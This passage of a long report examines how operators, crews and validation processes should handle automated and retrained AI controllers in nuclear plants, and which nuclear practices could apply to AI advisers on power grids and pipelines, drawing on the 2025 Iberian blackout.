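By the NRC's definitions, the experiment automated a single function and included a small amount of remote control, because commands crossed the site boundary. It falls well short of an autonomous system that can work for long periods and recover from its own failures. Stylianos Chatzidakis, PUR-1's associate director, hopes that staff in one control room could eventually monitor a fleet of reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away, at lower cost. The experiment is evidence that the communications can work,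 but it involved only one reactor, and the laboratory reports no measurements of the people supervising it, so it can't help determine how many operators a fleet would need.

### Does operator performance still matter?

If a reactor shuts itself down and natural circulation carries away the heat, the argument goes, a confused crew can't melt the core, so it hardly matters how well the crew performs. For a plant that meets all five Part 53 criteria, this argument is good, at least for accidents. It is also a better basis for cutting staff than a promise that operators will perform well, because the shutdown and cooling work even when operators are tired.

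But the criteria apply only to the accidents analysts have examined and the human errors they consider credible. Before 1979, an analyst might have thought it far-fetched that a crew would cut off emergency cooling because a tank looked too full, even though the crew at Davis-Besse had already done much the same thing. Credible errors will be hardest to list for new designs, because nobody has yet watched crews make mistakes with them.

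Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, is cautious for a similar reason. Its report *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) finds no reliable operating data yet to support the assumption that small reactors need fewer operators, which supporters often justify by citing passive safety and automation. The lack of data doesn't show that small crews are unsafe, but it means the first plants will have to base their staffing on analysis and simulator tests, whose limits are well known.

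#### The wrong reactor

Operators who run several identical reactors can act on the wrong one. Suppose a crew takes twenty control actions a day on each of six reactors and chooses the wrong reactor once in a thousand actions. It would make this mistake about every eight days. The crew would notice most of these mistakes quickly, and many would do no harm.

Passive safety doesn't make every operator error harmless. Before a technician works on the cooling system of reactor 3, for example, an operator might close the isolation valve on reactor 4 by mistake. Reactor 4 would then be running with its cooling path shut, and gravity can't push water through a closed valve. The technician at reactor 3 might also open a pipe that is still under pressure. A lockout that prevents anyone from closing the valve on a running reactor would protect reactor 4, but not the technician.

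Designers can reduce these errors by making the reactors easy to tell apart on the screens. But the crew also needs consistency, so a sensible design might keep the layout the same and give each reactor a prominent number and its own position in the room.

#### Six disturbances at once

When one crew runs several reactors, average workload is a poor guide to how many people the crew needs. Suppose each of six reactors has disturbances that need close attention for a total of twelve hours a year. If the disturbances are independent, two or more reactors will need attention at the same time for only about fifteen minutes a year, so a small crew would seem to be enough.

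If 5 percent of each reactor's disturbed time comes from grid faults, which affect all six reactors together, the crew faces six disturbed reactors at once for thirty-six minutes a year. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in a protection system, except that here the shared fault overloads the operators. An applicant that tests its crew with one disturbed reactor at a time would miss this overload.

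If every reactor can stay safe for days without operator action, the crew can deal with them one by one, and the overload is mainly an economic problem. A needless shutdown releases no radioactivity, but it could still leave people without power in the remote communities where developers hope to put small reactors.

#### The operator who might have to step in

*Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) lists reduced staffing, remote personnel and the central management of several facilities among the main challenges of small reactors. A single project may combine all three, so that an operator watches many reactors from far away, with few colleagues, and almost never intervenes. That may be acceptable if the operator's only emergency task is to press a shutdown button. But if the company also expects the operator to rescue the plant from an event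 that its designers didn't foresee, the operator will need the diagnostic skill that Bainbridge warned would fade without use.

If a company designs the plant so that nobody has to step in, it has to prove that the design achieves this. If it instead keeps the operator as a last line of defense, it has to pay for enough people, regular simulator practice, and tests in which the automation fails in ways the crew doesn't expect.

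## Whether one validation can cover a controller that keeps being retrained

Simulator tests of how a crew copes with failing automation apply only to the version of the automation in the simulator. The NRC's review guide, NUREG-0711, asks the owner to confirm that the installed design matches the validated one, and treats any later change as a modification that may need its own validation.

A retrained controller doesn't fit this arrangement, because its behavior can change every time the owner updates the learned model. One validation can cover the version that the crews tested and any fixed limits around it, but not a later version that changes what the operators have to do.

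### Three updates to one controller

The NRC expects a new validation when a modification may change the operators' tasks, change the speed, complexity or workload of a task, or affect interfaces and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. A minor change that should have little or no effect on workload or errors may not need one.

Suppose the invented plant installs a learned controller that keeps the water level in the steam generators at 50 percent by adjusting the main feedwater valves. If it can't hold the level, it sounds an alarm and hands control of the valves to an operator. The reactor trips automatically if the level falls to 20 percent. The table shows how the NRC's triggers would apply to three updates.

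| Update | Old version | New version | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Keeps the level within 2 points of its target | Keeps it within 1 point | Usually none |
| Different action in a familiar state | Opens the valves as soon as the level drops | Waits if the drop is likely to be temporary | Changed demands, possible conflict with a procedure |
| Different moment of handing back control | Hands over at 40 percent | Hands over at 30 percent | Changed demands |

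The first update probably needs no new validation, but the owner should still ask how operators use the controller's small errors. If a valve is starting to stick, the old version might let the level wobble, and an experienced operator would notice. The more accurate version could compensate and keep the level steady until the valve jams. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can camouflage a failure until it is too late to correct.

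The second update may improve the controller and still mislead its operators. When a turbine suddenly cuts its power, steam pressure rises and bubbles in the steam generators collapse, so the water level drops even though no water has been lost. Adding water at this point may overfill the generators a few minutes later, so the retrained controller waits. But an operator used to the old version may see the level falling while the valves stay still and conclude that the controller has failed. The operator then takes over and adds the water, which may overfill the generators. The procedure may require this if its writers assumed that a working controller always opens the valves when the level falls.

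The third update reduces the time available. If the level falls by 2 points a minute, the old version gives the operator ten minutes before the reactor trips, and the new one gives five. Suppose a quarter of crews need more than five minutes to stabilize the level, and none needs more than ten. The old version hands over twenty times a year, and the crews succeed every time. The new version handles more disturbances by itself and hands over only eight times a year, but crews are too slow in about two of those cases. The controller has improved if judged by how often it hands over, but the plant has gone from no trips of this kind to about two a year.

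### The same screen, a different task

The level, the valve positions and the "automatic" light look the same on the screen after each of these updates, so a check against the interface guidelines would find nothing wrong. Under the NRC's guide, the owner also checks that the installed design matches the validated one by comparing the interfaces, procedures and training materials with their design documents. A retrained model could pass that check too, because all three would be unchanged.

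Retraining can make the controller harder for operators to predict. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, points out that reactor operators can memorize the logic of conventional circuits and easily see when one isn't working as expected. Many AI systems give users little information about how they reach an output. Operators therefore have to learn what such a controller does by watching it, and retraining can make that knowledge wrong without any visible sign.

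Crews may also have few chances to relearn how the controller behaves. If sudden cuts in turbine power happen twice a year and six crews share the shifts equally, each crew sees one about every three years. With monthly updates, the owner would install thirty-six versions in that time, so a crew's expectations would nearly always come from a version that was no longer running.

The NRC's guide covers part of this problem. An owner who modifies a plant system but leaves the interface alone should identify any new demands on the operators and check whether the existing displays are good enough for the operators to meet them. If the change needs validation, the tests should cover every aspect of performance it affects, even if the screens are the same. But the owner has to know what changed in order to choose those tests. An engineer can say which situations a rewritten control rule applies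 to, but may have to run a retrained model to find out where its behavior has changed.

### The cost of validating every update

If eight crews each run twelve two-hour scenarios, a validation takes 192 crew-hours. Repeating it for every monthly update would take 2,304 crew-hours a year. Only one crew can use a full-scope simulator at a time, so the validations alone would exceed the yearly average of 2,000 simulator hours in the 1992 survey.

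The tests would also take too long. At forty hours a week, 192 hours is almost five weeks, so the next version would be due before the crews had finished testing the current one. With four licensed operators in each crew, the tests would take 9,216 operator hours a year, not counting training, pilot tests and analysis.

The NRC's guide also rules out reusing participants, so a plant with eight crews would run out of them after the first month. If the controller keeps changing, new crews might never finish practicing.

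### Ways to avoid a full validation every month

#### Freezing the model

The owner can train the model, validate it and leave it unchanged until the next refueling outage. If outages are eighteen months apart, one validation per outage takes an average of 128 crew-hours a year. The crews can train on the new version before the plant restarts, as they would for any other upgrade.

However, the plant keeps changing after the model is frozen. Suppose technicians replace a worn valve, and the new one lets through 10 percent more water at the same opening. The frozen model learned from data on the old valve, so it may add too much water until someone retrains it. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe two versions of this problem: *data drift*, in which the original data no longer represent the operating conditions, and *model drift*, in which the model no longer represents the process itself. Freezing also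 delays corrections, so an owner who finds an error in March may have to switch the controller off or keep running it with the error until the outage.

#### Fixed limits around the controller

A simple conventional system can limit what the learned controller does. It might keep the valves between 20 and 90 percent open, restrict how fast they move, and give control to a person or a conventional controller whenever the level leaves a set range. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that designers could then trust the architecture around the AI component rather than the component itself. Because retraining doesn't change the limits, engineers can analyze and test them once.

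The limits can also fix when handover happens. If the conventional system hands over at 40 percent, retraining can't lower that figure to 30. Retraining could still change the situation the operator inherits. For instance, the level might be falling at 4 points a minute instead of 2, which would leave the operator five minutes instead of ten.

Limits do more to protect the plant than to help operators understand it. The controller that waits during a temporary drop stays within every limit and still confuses the crew. A series of permitted actions can also do harm. In an example from the three regulators, an AI system analyzes turbine maintenance records to find work the plant can skip. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, which would shut down the reactor more often and put more demands on its safety systems. A limit on each recommendation might not prevent this.

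#### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a formal way to handle products that keep changing. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

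The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. If the provider specified a change at the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and described it in the technical documentation, the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" and doesn't require a new assessment. This rule determines which changes need another assessment, while an FDA plan also contains an agreed method for testing each change.

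A plan for the feedwater controller might allow monthly retraining on the plant's own data if the new version moves the valves in much the same way as the validated one in 500 recorded situations. Crews would test any version outside that tolerance. The plan has to compare every update with the version that the crews validated. If it allowed the handover level to move by 1 point from the previous version, ten updates could take it from 40 percent to 30 without breaking the rule.

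The plan covers only the changes its writers anticipated and the effects they chose to measure. Checking new versions is easier for software that reads medical images, because the manufacturer can score each one on a stored set of cases. Testing the controller on stored feedwater disturbances can show how it would respond, but not whether an operator would understand the response. Crews would still have to help set the tolerance by showing in the simulator how large a difference they can cope with.

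The closest existing US nuclear rule is 10 CFR 50.59, under which the owner judges each change against general criteria instead of an agreed plan. CNSC, ONR and NRC mention a "pre-determined change control and notification process" when discussing systems with considerable autonomy whose failure would have little effect on safety. They don't explain what the process would contain, and they don't propose it for systems whose failure could be serious.

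#### A short test of what changed

Engineers can also save crew time by first running the old and new versions through thousands of simulated disturbances without operators and comparing the valve movements, water levels and moments of handover. They then choose the few scenarios in which the differences matter most to a crew. With four crews and three two-hour scenarios, each test takes 24 crew-hours. Monthly updates would bring that to 288 crew-hours a year, an eighth of the time for full validations.

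The NRC's guide already allows something close to this for plant modifications, letting an owner test only the tasks that a modification involves instead of the whole range. For a retrained model, the computer comparison would identify those tasks.

The comparison can find differences only in the disturbances engineers simulate, and the measure they use may miss what matters to operators. A one-minute pause before a valve opens barely changes the total amount of water delivered, but it matters a lot to an operator deciding whether the controller has failed. The crew tests are also small, so even if all four crews pass a scenario, the true failure rate could be as high as 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would be sensible for these tests to include an important scenario that appears unchanged, in case the comparison missed a difference.

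#### Monitoring in service

Human performance monitoring, the last of the twelve elements in NUREG-0711, starts when the first fuel goes into the reactor and continues for the life of the plant. The owner tracks how well people perform, focusing on the actions most important to safety, and tries to catch a decline before it becomes dangerous. When performance gets worse, the owner has to find the cause and work out whether the same problem could occur elsewhere.

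The NRC says it does not intend owners to repeat the full validation periodically. It wants enough evidence to be confident that staff have kept the skills their training requires. This makes sense when the equipment is stable and people's skills are what is most likely to change. If the controller is retrained, operators could keep all their skills and still do worse, because those skills suit an earlier version.

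For the feedwater controller, the owner could record the version in use at every handover, how long the crew took to stabilize the level, and how often operators overrode the controller. A rise in overrides after an update would be an early warning that the controller's behavior no longer makes sense to the crew.

Serious problems would take longer to appear. The plant has eight handovers a year, fewer than one a month, so the owner would replace many versions before any handover had tested them. Ten similar plants sharing the same model would have about seven handovers a month, but a bad update would reach all ten at once. CNSC, ONR and NRC recognize that an AI system used at several reactor sites could cause a common-cause failure. Installing each update at one plant first would limit the damage, but then only that plant's handovers could test the update before the others installed it.

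The three regulators also recommend automated monitoring for data and model drift. This monitoring can detect when a model is becoming less accurate, but it wouldn't detect the problem with the third update, which was that a more capable controller left the crew with too little time.

These methods work better together. If a controller's mistakes could affect safety, the most defensible arrangement is probably to freeze the model between outages, put the output limits and the handover point in simple logic, and run a short crew test before each new version enters service. Monitoring could then collect evidence about one version for eighteen months instead of one month. More frequent updates are easier to justify if a bad one would only waste some power and the crew could quickly restore the old version.

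### What nuclear regulators have said so far

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC contains the clearest official statement on adaptive systems: because many AI systems change their behavior in response to new data, "previous performance confirmation can quickly become obsolete". The regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit a model too closely to its training data, and they advise owners to design operator training that can change along with the AI. They also want designers to decide how control passes from the AI to a person, and when and how the person can give it back.

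The regulators know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they say that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. If a failure could have very serious consequences, they think an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI. But their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and it sets no threshold for how far a retrained model may differ from the tested one.

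In the United States, an assessment that the NRC published in October 2024 examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC summarizes the result as a framework that is "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. (The agency's web pages now say "super intelligence" where they used to say AI, after an executive order changed the term, but the NRC says both refer to the same technologies.)

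Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports possible gaps in 71 of the guides, in eight categories. Several of these categories matter for a retrained controller, including one on periodic testing, monitoring and surveillance, one on software for critical applications, and one that includes training and human factors engineering. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assessment found that the existing software guides are as adequate for AI as for other programs but might need a supplement. "Generally sufficient" therefore seems to mean that the NRC can review an AI system under its present rules. It doesn't mean that the agency has decided when a retrained system needs new tests.

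The NRC is unlikely to settle that question with a new regulation soon. Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, says its working group preferred to write guidance and considered new rulemaking, relying on industry standards and changing nothing to be among the least attractive options. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), he calls the safety and engineering principles already used to license plants "a perfect starting point" and notes that AI has few agreed standards.

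Other regulators are still working out their methods. A route map for ONR (2026), dated March, suggests the main parts of a framework for assessing AI systems and a program of research to support it. In May, ONR (2026) published the results of a trial with other British regulators and several companies. It examined two systems that analyze images or video, which could help with monitoring and inspection. The trial provides useful experience with AI, but flagging a crack in a photograph raises fewer questions about handing over control than operating a valve does.

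OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a project that brings regulators, operators and technologists together to examine how a new technology might get from concept to deployment. Its first exercise was about an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants wanted tight boundaries to stop an AI system from working outside the conditions it was trained on. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested checking its output with fixed rules or physics models. They also recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance on subjects including safety envelopes and validation.

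The NRC has also tried out a review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for software that diagnoses faults in a sodium purification system. Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the method for evaluating it. The evaluators asked how the owner would decide that the model needed recalibration during operation, and they listed retraining among the possible sources of surprises after installation. They concluded that the accuracy required of an AI system should depend on how it affects the safety of the whole plant, but left the method for working that out to future research.

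## Which nuclear practices could work for AI-controlled grids and pipelines

While nuclear regulators practice on mock applications, grid operators already use machine learning every day, mostly to forecast demand. People still decide which lines to switch and which power plants to run, so for now nuclear practices would mainly apply to software that advises operators, and later to software that replaces them.

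### From forecasts to advice

*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, lists some current uses of AI. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts demand with a predictive model. Other companies use AI to find damaged equipment in drone photographs, spot trees growing toward power lines, and calculate how much current a line can carry in the day's weather. The example of this last use was a demonstration at the California utility PG&E. Much of this work happens away from the control desk, and Dziho calls AI a tool, not a replacement for operators.

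ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues for going further and giving operators real-time recommendations, which would help them decide faster. A transmission operator already uses one such adviser, GridOptions, in its control room. When a line is likely to be overloaded, the software offers several plans for relieving it, and the operators choose one and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI advisers in any grid control room and says the use of such tools is still at an early stage.

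Large language models are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a testbed that connects them to grid simulation software so engineers can request studies in ordinary language. A survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), covers more ambitious research, including Grid-Agent, a system that looks for overloads and out-of-range voltages and works out how to correct them.

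AI might also help with alarms. Kroposki (2025) points out in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off a great many alarms. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems AI could ease.

Public accounts of AI in pipeline control rooms are scarcer. Leak-detection software has long compared the amount of oil or gas entering a line with the amount leaving it. Machine learning may help distinguish a leak from an ordinary change in pressure, but a controller (the pipeline industry's term for an operator) normally decides whether to shut down the line.

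Published experiments that time working grid crews with and without an AI adviser are hard to find. Operators' use of GridOptions shows that they can fit such a tool into their work, but only tests would show whether they make better decisions with it and notice when it is wrong.

### Why a grid has no safe place to stop

A reactor crew in trouble can shut the reactor down and keep it cool. A pipeline company can usually stop its pumps and close its valves, although a gas line that supplies a city can't stay shut for long. A grid has to keep supplying power while its operators deal with the problem. On April 28, 2025, the grid failed completely in mainland Spain and Portugal, but Spain's nuclear plants faced a loss of outside power, which their safety analyses cover. The nuclear regulator CSN (2026) has reviewed the plants' response.

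A nuclear plant also has a fairly stable list of accidents to prepare for. A grid with 200 lines has 200 ways to lose one line and 19,900 ways to lose two, and the consequences depend on which other lines are already out of service. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren calculate that 22.9 percent of Spain's 400-kilovolt network, by length, was switched out at 9 a.m. on the day of the blackout. The network then changed during the morning, as operators reconnected ten circuits before the collapse.

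NERC (2026), which writes reliability standards for North American grids, warned that large computing loads such as data centers had cut their demand in ways planning studies didn't predict. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), these drops happen in seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

Responsibility is also more divided than at a nuclear plant, where one licensee can rewrite a procedure or order a new display. At 12:15 on the day of the blackout, Spain's grid operator asked its Portuguese counterpart to cut the flow of power between them to 2,000 megawatts. The Portuguese operator wanted to keep it at 2,500 for the rest of the hour, and they agreed to make the cut at 13:00. Even if an AI adviser had recommended the right action, the two operators might still not have carried it out in time.

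Pipelines fall between nuclear plants and grids. One company often controls a whole line, and a pipeline has fewer kinds of serious events than a grid, with ruptures, leaks and pressure surges among the main ones.

### Ninety seconds in Spain

The Iberian blackout is a useful test of manual backup because investigators published an almost second-by-second account of it. None of the causes they listed involved AI.

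The collapse began with high voltage. The voltage on a line depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish operators could connect or disconnect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors.

The table combines the timeline in the Spanish government's June 2025 report with the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, on the investigation it organized.

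| Time | What happened on the grid | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Voltage and frequency began to swing back and forth, for almost five minutes | Cut exports to France, connected five lines, disconnected four shunt reactors because voltage was low |
| 12:19 | A second swing lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds | Cut exports again, connected two more lines |
| 12:22 | Voltage began to rise | Connected five shunt reactors between 12:26 and 12:28 |
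| 12:26 | Voltage was high but within limits | Arranged for a gas plant to start, at 14:00 at the earliest |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began a fast, steady rise | |
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnected, with a loss of 355 megawatts | |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 megawatts | |
| 12:33:18 | Voltage passed the level that generators must withstand, and a chain reaction followed | |
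| 12:33:21 | The lines to France and Morocco disconnected | |
| 12:33:29 | The last generator disconnected | |

The chain reaction began 78 seconds into the final voltage rise. At the Olmedilla substation, voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in the first 57 seconds, or about 0.26 kilovolts a second. An alarm set at 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in Portugal, would have sounded after about 27 seconds, giving operators about 30 seconds before the first large loss of generation and 51 seconds before the chain reaction. An alarm set at Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts would have sounded too late to help.

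Operators took about a minute to disconnect the first shunt reactors after the 12:03 swing began. When voltage began rising at 12:22, they connected the first reactor after four minutes and the fifth after six. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since the voltage was still within limits. But even their quickest response that day would have used up all the time the earlier alarm allowed. ENTSO-E's panel found that about 58 percent of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and that manual switching was too slow to add the rest.

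Faster switching might not have been enough either. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that shunt reactors can't replace generators that continuously adjust to the voltage. The company had an interest in blaming the generators, but ENTSO-E's panel also found their voltage support inadequate. Red Eléctrica reported new abrupt voltage variations in September 2025, after the blackout, according to CNMC (2025), Spain's energy regulator.

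A person therefore can't back up a controller, AI or otherwise, that has to stop a voltage rise like this one. The backup must be automatic equipment that doesn't share the controller's software.

In the half hour before the collapse, by contrast, operators had time to think and act. They stopped the swings by reducing exports and adding connections, but the panel found that these measures also reduced the load on each line, which pushes voltage up. According to pv magazine's account of the final report, the operators had no live comparison of how much reactive power the system needed and how much the generators were absorbing. The crew at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with pressure and temperature. An AI adviser could help by showing such side effects, but it could do harm if it recommended a way to stop the swings without checking the voltage.

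### What the existing rules already cover

In the United States, grid operators follow NERC's reliability standards, and pipeline companies follow federal control room rules (49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids). The table lists the requirement closest to each nuclear practice. The costs are rough judgments.

| Practice | Nearest grid requirement | Nearest pipeline requirement | Likely cost |
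|---|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | Certified operators in real-time posts | Written roles and authority for each controller | Low, a few weeks of analysis |
| Important human actions | Correcting breaches of the most critical limits within 30 minutes at most | Closing valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture, on newer lines | Low for pipelines, higher for grids because the list keeps changing |
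| Full-scope simulators | Simulation in emergency training, for companies responsible for those critical limits | Simulator or tabletop exercises | High, especially keeping the model up to date |
| Crew validation | Training standards, which cover the people but not the design | Display guidance, and checks of screens against field equipment | Moderate, several weeks of simulator time |
| Discrepancy tracking | Reports of specified events | Review of reportable accidents for control room causes | Low |
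| Diverse manual backup | Plans for cutting off customers by hand, and backup control centers | Yearly test of the communication plan for manual operation | Moderate, or high if it has to be automatic |
| Staffing tests | Certification, but no set crew size | Yearly check of each controller's workload | Moderate, mostly crew time |
| In-service monitoring | Checks on the quality of live data | Monthly check for false alarms, silenced alarms and typed-in values | Low to moderate, mostly logging and analysis |

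Pipeline companies start with an advantage because their rules already account for mistakes caused by control room design. Grid standards focus more on what operators must achieve and how well they are trained.

### Deciding what people should do

Function allocation works if someone can say how quickly each job must be done and has the authority to assign it to a person or a machine. A pipeline company usually meets both conditions. In crude oil, a pressure wave travels roughly a kilometer a second, so the surge from a valve that slams shut can reach a pump station 30 kilometers away in about half a minute. The company can assign surge protection to automatic equipment and leave a person to decide how to respond to a suspected small leak.

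Grid companies can also sort jobs by speed, but they can't assign all of them. In Spain, voltage control depended partly on generators owned by other companies. Several large generators reached the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, according to POWER Magazine, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for missing the requirement. The strongest objection to copying the nuclear method is that allocating jobs means little if no one can enforce the allocation. Still, the analysis costs little and would at least show which jobs depend on another company's equipment. European companies will need something like it anyway, because the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, as *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* notes.

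A list of important human actions is useful only if the events behind it are reasonably stable. The pipeline rule on ruptures is close to the nuclear approach because it requires an action within thirty minutes. However, the thirty minutes start when the company identifies the rupture, not when the pipe breaks. Suppose a broken line loses 1,000 cubic meters of oil an hour. If a confusing screen delays recognition by twelve minutes, the line spills another 200 cubic meters, and the company can still meet the limit. A nuclear analyst would count those twelve minutes as part of the time required. An AI leak alarm would be worth having if it shortened that delay without raising so many false alarms that controllers began to wait for a second sign.

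For grids, the objection is that a list made today may be wrong tomorrow. A company could partly solve this by listing types of action, such as reducing exports or connecting a shunt reactor. Software that already checks what would happen if a line failed could then calculate how much time is available for each action on the current network. But this would miss events nobody has modeled, such as the sudden drops in computing demand that surprised NERC.

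### Simulators, crews and staffing

A full-scope simulator has to behave like the real system in the situations that matter. Pipeline simulators can calculate flow and pressure well enough for many tests, and the main gap is that the US rule lets companies use tabletop exercises instead. Grid training simulators are harder to get right. One that updates the network every few seconds can show an overloaded line, but it would lose detail in the last twenty seconds before Spain's cascading failure. A grid simulator also needs a realistic model of neighboring grids and of thousands of small generators. If the planning model doesn't predict a failure, a simulator built from the same model won't show it to the crew.

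That is a strong objection to using a simulator to prove that a grid is safe under AI control, but a weaker one to using it to test advisers, which deal with problems that develop over minutes. A grid company could adopt the nuclear requirement that a simulator's interface and timing be accurate, and test only events that the model can represent.

Crew validation also needs a finished design and enough crews. Both industries can freeze a version of an adviser for a test, but a company may have only a handful of crews, the same small-sample problem a nuclear plant has. Companies that buy the same adviser could pool their results. But an adviser might mislead crews on one network and not on another, so pooled tests would be best for questions that don't depend on the network, such as whether operators notice that the advice is out of date.

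A staffing test needs a realistic busy period, such as the one in the Spanish timeline. Between 12:04 and 12:28, the grid operator connected seven lines and made thirteen changes to shunt reactors, while also negotiating with France and Portugal and calling power plants to find one that could start quickly. A company that wants to use AI to justify a smaller crew should test that crew during a half hour this busy, with the AI adviser switched off for part of it.

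Pipeline companies have to check each controller's workload every year, but an average over a quiet month could hide the hour when two lines develop problems at once. The main objection to staffing tests is cost, because a crew large enough for the worst half hour will have little to do on most days. Companies could instead keep extra qualified people on call, but only for problems that leave them enough time to arrive and understand the situation.

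### Backup by hand

Pipelines often have the time and the independent readings and controls that manual backup requires. A controller can stop the pumps from a separate panel, and a field crew can close a valve by hand. But a valve forty kilometers from the nearest crew may be half an hour's drive away. The yearly test of communications for manual operation is a good start, but a nuclear reviewer would also want to know how long the drive takes in bad weather.

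On a grid, manual backup suits problems like a line overload that builds over half an hour, and it suits restoration after a blackout. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Crews restarted hydroelectric plants that didn't need outside power, built small islands of supply around them and around the lines from France and Morocco, and then joined the islands. An AI adviser could help plan the sequence, but the company should make sure crews can do it without the adviser, whose computers and data links may be down too.

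People are worth keeping as a backup to AI control, even though they are too slow to help in some situations, such as the last ninety seconds in Spain. The company has to be clear about which situations a person can handle, and pay for automatic protection in the others.

The backup also has to be independent in practice. Many of the AI systems in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* check their recommendations with conventional grid-calculation software, which should catch some bad advice. But if a database wrongly lists a disconnected line as available, the AI and the software will both treat it as usable. This is a common-cause failure, and a second calculation with the same database won't reveal the error. The operator needs separate evidence, such as a current reading of zero on the line.

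### Learning from small faults

Discrepancy tracking may be the easiest nuclear practice to copy. It needs a record of each problem, someone with the authority to fix it, and a check that the fix worked. Grid companies already do part of this. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) requires staff to report certain events by email before the end of the shift, with a brief report due within ten days. Pipeline companies must look for control room causes when they review reportable accidents.

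These systems begin with an event serious enough to report. A human engineering discrepancy can be much smaller, such as two substations with similar names or advice that stays on the screen after the problem has gone. The main benefit of the nuclear method is finding such discrepancies before an accident.

After a major European blackout, a single panel investigates on everyone's behalf. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes a panel of 49 members, including regulators, led by experts from unaffected companies. The panel published its final report almost eleven months after the blackout. Such a panel is good at finding problems that cross company boundaries, but an AI adviser might have been updated several times before the panel finished.

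The strongest objection to wider fault tracking is legal, because a record of a fault that a company didn't fix can be used as evidence against it after an accident. ENTSO-E's panel addressed this by stating that its report didn't assign liability. Regulators could offer some protection for early reports of minor faults, but would have to exclude companies that ignore serious ones.

In-service monitoring could produce useful evidence faster on grids than in nuclear plants. A nuclear crew may have to take over from a controller only a few times a year, while an advisory system on a busy grid might make ten recommendations a day. The grid company can soon learn how often operators accept the recommendations and how often they turn out well. It needs to record the software version and the state of the network with each recommendation, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change in results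 came from an update or from a new power line.

But the log can't show whether operators still check the AI's recommendations. If their acceptance rate rises from 80 to 99 percent, the adviser may have improved, or the operators may have got used to pressing "accept". The rare event that would show which is true might not happen for years.

### A validation plan for an AI dispatch adviser

Suppose a grid company wants an AI adviser that recommends how to relieve overloaded lines. The adviser could suggest switching lines, changing the output of power plants or reducing exports. Operators would have to approve and carry out every action. The company and all the figures below are invented.

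#### Setting the limits

The company first works out which problems the adviser may handle. The table lists how many minutes a crew needs to relieve an overload.

| Step | No adviser | Correct advice | Wrong advice that the crew rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the overload | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read and check the advice | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Work out a remedy by hand | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Agree on it with the other companies involved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
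| Carry it out | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** | **15** |

A crew without the adviser finishes in twelve minutes, but one that gets wrong advice and rejects it takes fifteen, which is too long if the line can tolerate the overload for only fourteen. The company adds five minutes to the fifteen to allow for other mistakes, so it uses the adviser only when at least twenty minutes are available. For faster problems, it relies on automatic protection or on procedures that crews have practiced.

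The average time would be a misleading test. If the adviser is wrong in a fraction e of cases and crews always notice, the average is 8 + 7e minutes, which stays below the 12 minutes crews take unaided until e reaches 57 percent. An adviser that was wrong half the time would lower the average to 11.5 minutes but make crews late whenever time was short.

#### Testing the software first

Engineers freeze the model and run it on data recorded on past days, including days when many lines were out of service. They use separate software to check every recommendation for overloads and bad voltages. They also give the model wrong data, such as a line that the database lists as connected when it isn't.

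Overall accuracy isn't a good pass mark here, so the company should set separate limits for missed dangers and false alarms. In one of Dziho's demonstrations, a model labeled each of 45 points on a test network as normal or at risk of bad voltage. It was right 84 percent of the time but missed five of the 21 points at risk. Dziho presents the model only as a proof of concept, and it used a single snapshot of the network.

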